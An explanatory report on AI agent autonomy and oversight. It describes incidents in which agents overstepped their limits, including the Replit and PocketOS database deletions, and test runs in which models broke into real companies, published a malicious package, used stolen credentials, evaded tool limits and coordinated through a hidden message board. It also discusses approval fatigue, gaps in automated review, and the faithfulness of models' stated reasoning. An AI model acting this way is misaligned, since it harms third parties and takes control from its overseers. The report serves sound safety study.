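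A turn in Claude Code lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn is about 45 seconds. Turn length grew mainly among the longest turns, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and ambition contributed. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled.

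Turn length is an imperfect measure of unattended work, because the user may be watching the whole time and a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people up to April 2026 reports that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Both Claude Code samples come from interactive sessions, so they leave out runs that other software starts with nobody present.

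Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few per cent. Counting calls gives more weight to work done in many small steps, since a programming job with 200 file edits counts 200 times and a restaurant booking perhaps three times. The mix also depends on the product. Productivity and learning tasks dominated at the AI search company Perplexity, according to a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues that Anthropic cites.

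Only 0.8% of the calls in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls a day would make at least one on 55% of days. They probably cluster in certain jobs, so some agents would make them much more often than others.

The 0.8% is also hard to interpret because Claude classified each call from its context. Deleting a database is reversible if someone has a recent copy elsewhere, but that may not be apparent from the call itself. Claude also judged that 73% of calls had a human involved in some way, but Anthropic's checks found that it often reported human involvement where there was none.

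Anthropic's data cover only one company's models, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying records. The researchers could not link API calls into whole tasks or tell a real cryptocurrency trade from a simulated one. The riskiest group of calls, which planted backdoors to steal access keys, probably consisted mostly of security tests. The analysis also dropped any group with too few calls or customers, so it leaves out unusual uses where a rare disaster might occur. Above all, it describes what agents did and how risky that looked, but not what went wrong afterwards, which has to be learned from individual cases.

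### Deleted databases and files

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it still had write access to the live database. It ran a command that deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked and that the data could not be restored. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway and recovered the data.

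In April 2026, a Claude model running in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and the volume turned out to hold live data. Accounts differ on which credential the agent used. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, it found an access token in an unrelated file. The token had been made for managing web domains but could also be used to delete storage. The same command deleted the volume's backups, which were stored with it, though Railway later recovered the data.

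Both accounts come mainly from the customers who lost the data. They had direct access to the agent's messages, but they also had a dispute with the companies whose products they were using.

In September 2026 an agent deleted 48,000 files after mishandling Windows junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to a folder elsewhere on the computer. If a program deletes the junction's contents instead of only the junction itself, it deletes the files in the other folder. Programmers have made the same mistake in their own scripts, so this case is weaker evidence about language models in particular than the other two.

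Less dramatic cases seldom reach the press. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour on real websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact, but outsiders can't check this because it withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

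### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

The best-documented incidents happened during tests, but the agents entered real systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Developers run these exercises before releasing a model to find out how dangerous it could be, and they switch off the filters that would normally block an attack.

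On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from such a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark and had been helping one another through an internal message board that OpenAI did not know they were using.

Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found six runs in which Claude had broken into real organisations, four of them involving the same company. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a seventh that the first search had missed.

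All seven took place in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The table follows Anthropic's September assessment, and for Opus 4.7 it describes the most aggressive of the four runs.

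| Model | Why it looked outside the exercise | What it did there | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It accidentally made its target unreachable and could not abort the task | Used a password it found to become administrator, changed settings and read one person's details | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
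| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into a neighbouring system, took files and planted a remote-control script | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It read that its target would install a software package that did not yet exist | Published a malicious package under that name and used stolen credentials to enter a real company's database | The session timed out |

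The Mythos 5 run worried Anthropic most. The package had to go on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. To open an account there, Claude needed an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one, then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software, installed the package. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, which Claude used to enter the firm's live database. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package within an hour.

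Early in this run, Claude wrote that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided that the internet it could see was simulated. One of its reasons was that the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct. When the security scanners installed the package, Claude described them as scripted parts of the exercise.

Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. The first conclusion fits some cases better than others. Opus 4.7 wrote plainly that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated either. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work.

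CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a vulnerability in another company's system and reportedly changed something inside it. Irregular said this involved the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the Meta and Anthropic models could reach the internet because of a configuration error, whereas OpenAI's agent found and exploited an unknown flaw to do so.

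Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), in one run it guessed passwords until one worked, and in two others it used credentials exposed in public code. Irregular had given the fictional company in its test a name that matched a real web domain. Google says that Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as real, that nothing was damaged, and that the behaviour was not misalignment. Anthropic had taken much the same view of its own cases in July, before investigating them more closely.

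The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all came from one testing firm's mistakes, so they are not independent. But they show that models from three developers would use such an opening. The number of Meta and Google runs that had the same opening and did not use it is unknown.

### Why an agent's explanation does not establish a cause

After the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, the agents wrote confessions that many news reports quoted. When a model is asked why it deleted a database, it generates a plausible answer from the session record and the question. It has no log of the computation that produced the command. The record contains real evidence, so the answer may be right, but a person could reach the same conclusion by reading the record. The answer may also be wrong, as the Replit agent's was about the rollback.

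In July, Anthropic described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In September, the company wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said about them.

The later investigation shows that a model's account depends on how it is questioned. When the investigators paused the Opus 4.7 record and asked the model whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted this permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none. Neither answer establishes what caused the attack. The second may be partly a response to pressure, as with the models in *Are You Sure?* that gave up their answers when challenged.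 Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told that its reply was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

Better evidence comes from changing one thing in the record, rerunning the model from that point and counting what it does. For Opus 4.7, investigators added evidence either that the company was real or that access was forbidden.

| Change to the record | Runs that still touched the company's system |
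|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The outcome depended on whether the model had been refused permission. Proof that the company was real made no difference, which is consistent with the model having already described it as real.

Mythos 5's behaviour did not match its stated reason. Adding signs of a real internet when it was about to commit to the malicious package raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only a blunt statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22% of runs.

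Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool result from the run on its own classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems, so the model was capable of interpreting the evidence correctly. During the run, however, it clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Something in the long context, possibly the model's own recent activity, changed how it interpreted the same text. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 90% of the time when it came last in the context, but only 40% of the time when three turns of the model's work followed it.

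These experiments also have weaknesses. Another model simulated the replies of outside systems, a model also graded many of the results, and the record already contained earlier misbehaviour that Claude might simply have continued. Comparisons between versions of a record are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Replaying a run can also show that one good outcome was misleading. In July, Anthropic noted with cautious optimism that its newest model, the internal one, had stopped by itself after recognising a real company. When the investigators replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

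### Separating model error from permissions and backups

One way to identify the causes of an incident is to ask which single change would have prevented it. At PocketOS, any of three changes would have prevented the lasting loss. The model could have asked before deleting anything. A token limited to web domains would have made the deletion impossible whatever the model chose. Backups kept elsewhere would have made the deletion a temporary interruption. It therefore makes little sense to assign the model a percentage of the responsibility, such as 40%.

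At Replit, the instruction to change nothing existed only as text in the model's context, and the model still had permission to change everything. The model disregarded the instruction, but relying on it was also a mistake in the set-up. Lemkin's loss was brief more because he had a working way to reverse it, which PocketOS lacked, than because of any difference in how the agents behaved.

The intrusions also had an external cause, a wrong setting that left the test machines unsealed. If they had been sealed off as intended, no real company would have been affected. But the setting can't explain everything, because AISI got a similar result without such an error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag test, as was then its practice. In nine of 43 runs,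 the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Models also behave differently when given the same opportunity. Anthropic built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The figure was 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. An automated investigator was trying to provoke this behaviour, which probably raised all the rates, but the network settings can't explain the differences between models.

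Part of the difference comes from a training decision. Anthropic had early versions of tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one trained without them, which employees found more usable. The company now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks scored 2.8 out of 10 for biased reasoning (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for the released model.

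The design of the exercise also affected the model's behavior. When the investigators gave the internal research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of losing its target. An agent with no acceptable way to give up will keep looking for something else to try. An airline's agent is in the same position if it is told to rebook every passenger on a cancelled flight and has no way to report that it can't.

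### Unreported cases and unknown totals

The people best placed to notice these incidents often missed them. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions, and neither had Anthropic, although the earliest intrusion it disclosed in July dated from April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out for a second time until Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it.

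A company that notices an incident may not disclose it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the Gemini intrusions at the end of July and felt that they did not require public disclosure. It confirmed them in September. A developer that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds can therefore look worse than one that does neither. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records, including training runs, and found nothing else as serious. That is somewhat reassuring, but the company was checking itself, it used its own model as the second-stage reviewer, and its first search had missed a case. METR has since agreed to investigate independently.

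Public tallies of incidents add errors of their own. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries for what appears to be the same Meta intrusion, so anyone counting entries would count it twice. The entries, both with AI-written summaries, also differ on whether the intrusion caused harm. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports changes to the other company's systems and classes them as harm to property.

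When the total number of runs is known, it still has to fit the question being asked. Anthropic found six intrusions in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while the institute found nine in 43, or about one in five. Both searches include Mythos 5, but the rates can differ without either being wrong, because most of Anthropic's runs involved other exercises or other models, and many probably never led towards a real system. Anthropic's figure combines how often an agent finds an opening with how often it exploits one. Nobody has published either rate for deployed agents.

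## Approval, permissions and monitoring: evidence and disagreement

Approval, narrower permissions or separate backups could each have prevented the lasting loss at PocketOS. Operators can also monitor an agent as it works, or give it more freedom only after it has done well with less. These measures catch different errors, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Human approval before an action

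With approval switched on, the scaffold shows a tool call to the user and executes it only if the user agrees. This can stop any error that the user recognises from the request, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they do refuse when they have something substantial to judge.

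Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people notice dangerous approval requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than a developer working on their own code, so 13.6% may underestimate the refusal rate in ordinary use. That doesn't explain why the rate fell within sessions, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

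Attention understandably fades when checking requests takes time and almost all of them are safe. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in a thousand is dangerous, a user who checks each for ten seconds spends 33 minutes a day to find one dangerous request per working week. Each safe request makes the next seem safe too, and every refusal delays the user's own work. The user may also be unable to tell much from the request itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

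Many users stop reviewing requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or turned off approval requests for shell commands. In its earlier usage study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which is different from preventing harm.

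Knowing the risks does not seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. Heavier use didn't explain this gap. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code and 67% among the others. Only 20% kept or audited a log of the agent's actions, so many of the rest would find it hard to reconstruct what they had approved.

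People supervise agents better when approval requests are few and clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused each action individually. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

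| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 |
| User's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 |

Even the lowest of these rates is well above 13.6%. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions instead of shell commands, made at most 18 decisions, and encountered unrequested actions often enough to stay alert. Some of the actions they approved were also harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed and may have welcomed.

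In the second design, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so a person had approved each one that went ahead. Rules did not solve this problem, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The reason is unclear, and the comparison is less secure because Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group.

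A scaffold could also try to learn rules from a user's past approvals. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, advise against treating past approvals as stable preferences, after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115. Someone who approves ten deletions in a row may be doing so because they are tired, and a standing permission based on those approvals would still allow deletions after they had rested.

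### Automated review

Because of approval fatigue, Anthropic made automated review the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. A second model reads each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

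This check blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the testers, including 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have blocked only six more.

The figures come from the company that sells the product, and commands chosen to be clearly dangerous are the easiest to catch. The check at first missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. It is less clear how often the check blocks actions needlessly. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the check is useful, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

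Letting the agent look for another way to do what was blocked can also defeat the purpose of the block. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent could use the shell to get around limits that applied only to the scaffold's built-in tools. For example, when the scaffold refused to read a file, the agent could print the file's contents with a shell command. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users state whether a refusal covers a single action or the whole approach.

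### Permissions and reversibility

Limits on access work even when no one is paying attention. An agent whose credential opens only one folder can't delete files in another, however badly it misunderstands the task. The limit has to apply to the files or accounts themselves. Filters that block specific commands are much weaker, because an agent that can't use `rm` to delete a file can use `find -delete` or a line of Python.

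Permissions are hard to set because nobody knows in advance everything an agent will need. In some of the reports, tight sandboxes blocked software builds and test suites, so users switched the protection off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

Reversibility limits the damage from actions that permissions allow. Among the cases with a known outcome, 40% of the losses were permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than one they fixed quickly, so the share of losses that are permanent may be lower in ordinary use.

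Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that makes an agent's changes provisional. The agent's edits and deletions go to a holding area, leaving the original files unchanged. After each command, the system records a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back and try something else. Only the user can accept or discard the changes at the end. Because reading a secret can't be undone, the system asks the user before allowing access to sensitive locations.

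Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the goal and the agents left them, but the user could still reject them in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed the user less. The final review is still a form of approval, and a tired user may approve the changes without checking them. But it happens once per session and shows what happened to the files, whereas a request before each command shows only the command. YoloFS can't recall an email or restore a database on another company's server.

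Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space by deleting last year's draft reports from a shared folder. The table compares how each measure would handle four possible errors.

| Error | Approval of each command | Access to the drafts folder only | Provisional changes with a final review | Backup the agent can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A badly written path points to the user's home folder | Stops it if the user spots the mistake | Stops it | Lets the user reverse it | Restores the files |
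| A final report is among the drafts | Stops it if the request lists the files and the user notices | No effect | Lets the user reverse it if they notice | Restores the file |
| A clean-up script sends a password from another folder to a stranger | No effect if the request shows only the script's name | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| The agent finds a password in another folder and deletes the online copies | Stops it if the user knows what the password opens | Stops it | No effect | Restores the copies |

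Access limits prevent three of the errors but don't stop the agent from acting on the wrong file in the right folder. The backup can reverse every deletion but can't make the stolen password secret again. Running the job on a copy of the folder first would probably expose the first two errors, provided the test system had no credentials for the live one.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

A monitor, whether a person or another model, can also read what the agent writes before it acts. This works only if the text is informative. Reasoning is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects the factors that determined what the model did. Readable reasoning can still be unfaithful if it leaves out the decisive factor.

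Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average was 53.9% for hints that stated the user's opinion.

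It may be more useful to ask whether agents do what they say they will do. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined this in simulated poker, where a program can compare every decision with a reference action. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. The models' decisions matched their reasoning less reliably, since they sometimes misapplied rules they had just written down. Together with Mouseli and Moayedi's finding that agents act on substituted reasoning, this suggests that a monitor can often learn what an agent is about to do, even if it can't rely on the stated reasons. But a poker-playing agent has no motive to hide its next move from a monitor, so these results are weak evidence about agents that do.

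A monitor can be useful even if an agent's stated reasoning isn't completely faithful. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reasoning that omits the influence of a hint is unfaithful, but if it includes a plan to delete the wrong folder, a monitor can still stop the deletion. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for measuring faithfulness and monitorability separately.

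Buyers can't easily compare models on the faithfulness of their chain-of-thought reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI test faithfulness by different methods, and Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically in its safety reports. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

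### Reviewing what an agent remembers

When an agent writes its own memory, reviewers have that memory to check as well as the agent's actions. A deletion happens once, but a stored lesson such as "folders named 'old' are safe to delete" can affect every later task. The lesson may look harmless when the agent stores it, because it was true of the folder it came from. A reviewer who approves only actions will see the lesson's effects one action at a time, perhaps long after the agent stored it.

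Reviewing a lesson requires different information from reviewing an action. The reviewer needs to know which attempt produced it, whether that attempt really succeeded, and when the lesson applies. Tang and colleagues used a fixed form and tests before storing a lesson, and these supply part of this information.

Undoing an agent's action should include undoing what the agent learned from it. If a user discards a session's file changes, including a deletion, but the scaffold keeps the lesson from that session, the agent may make the same deletion next time.

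Reviewers should also check what the memory leaves out. Scaffolds shorten long sessions by replacing earlier text with a summary. In 28 of the file-misuse reports, this had removed the user's instructions from the context, so the agent could no longer follow them, however well its developer had trained it.

### Staged autonomy and legal duties

An operator can start with close review and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is taking this approach in a pilot, approved in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so its permissions stay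 narrow even when review becomes lighter.

The stages reveal common errors more reliably than rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in 20, the first 100 patients would almost certainly expose it. If it made one with one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be 90% among the first 100 patients and 61% among the first 500. These figures assume that the physician recognises every mistake. The approval studies give some reason to doubt that, although a physician reading a prescription has a clearer task than a programmer reading shell commands. If the company replaced the model after the 500th patient, it would have to repeat the early stages, because the evidence applies only to the system that produced it.

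In Utah, oversight is part of an arrangement that the state authorised, while the European Union has more general rules. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can understand their output, override it and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, and an agent that edits code or changes flights would not normally count as high-risk. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The EU's data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone.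 Where it permits them, the person can usually demand that a human intervene.

### How much autonomy should agents have?

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, meaning agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people have set. Their reason, in Anthropic's summary, is that risk increases with autonomy. They favour systems that leave some control with a person, because each decision handed to the agent removes a chance for someone to catch a mistake.

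In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI gradually, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They would control it with ordinary safety engineering, such as minimal permissions, audits, monitoring and fail-safes. The reliability project at Princeton University, to which Kapoor contributed, applies similar thinking to agents, recommending minimum standards of consistency and safety before deployment and incident reporting afterwards. It also sets stricter standards for agents that work alone than for assistants whose output a person reviews. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may be acceptable as an assistant but not as the manager of a database.

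Others object that constant approval defeats the purpose of using an agent. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company reports that business users of automated review complete about 25% more code contributions, though more enthusiastic users may have adopted it sooner. Anthropic gains commercially from agents that run for longer, but researchers without that interest share some of its doubts about approval. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) drew on fieldwork in a biology laboratory to argue that a human in the loop is not enough, and that the people involved also need, among other things, adequate knowledge of what the system can and can't do.

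These positions are closer than they sound, and much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and by Mitchell and colleagues' definition, an agent confined to one folder is not fully autonomous, even if it works overnight without asking for approval.

The measured share of errors that human approval catches ranges from about 5% late in a coding session to about 60% in Yan's short simulation. Giving up approval would reduce safety only slightly at the lower rate, but a great deal at the higher one. The rate probably depends on how many requests people must review and how clear those requests are, both of which designers can change.

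Another question is whether risk rises with autonomy when permissions stay the same. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. If fewer human decisions always meant more risk, the sessions with automated review should have had the higher rate. But users chose their own settings and the sample contained only flagged sessions, so the comparison can't settle the question. An experiment would have to assign the settings at random and give both groups of agents the same access.

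The disagreement also depends on how much of the harm people can reverse. Very few of the tool calls in Anthropic's usage study appeared irreversible, which favours letting agents act and correcting them afterwards. The file-misuse reports include permanent losses, which favour stopping some actions beforehand. If a small, identifiable group of actions causes most of the lasting harm, approval could cover only those actions, and agents could take the rest without it. The `setup.py` example shows that these actions can be hard to identify, because a command that looks routine can lead to a permanent loss.

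Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends partly on adoption being gradual. That assumption fits Utah, where the state decides when an AI system may prescribe. It fits programming less well, where programmers can turn approval off without a regulator's permission. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
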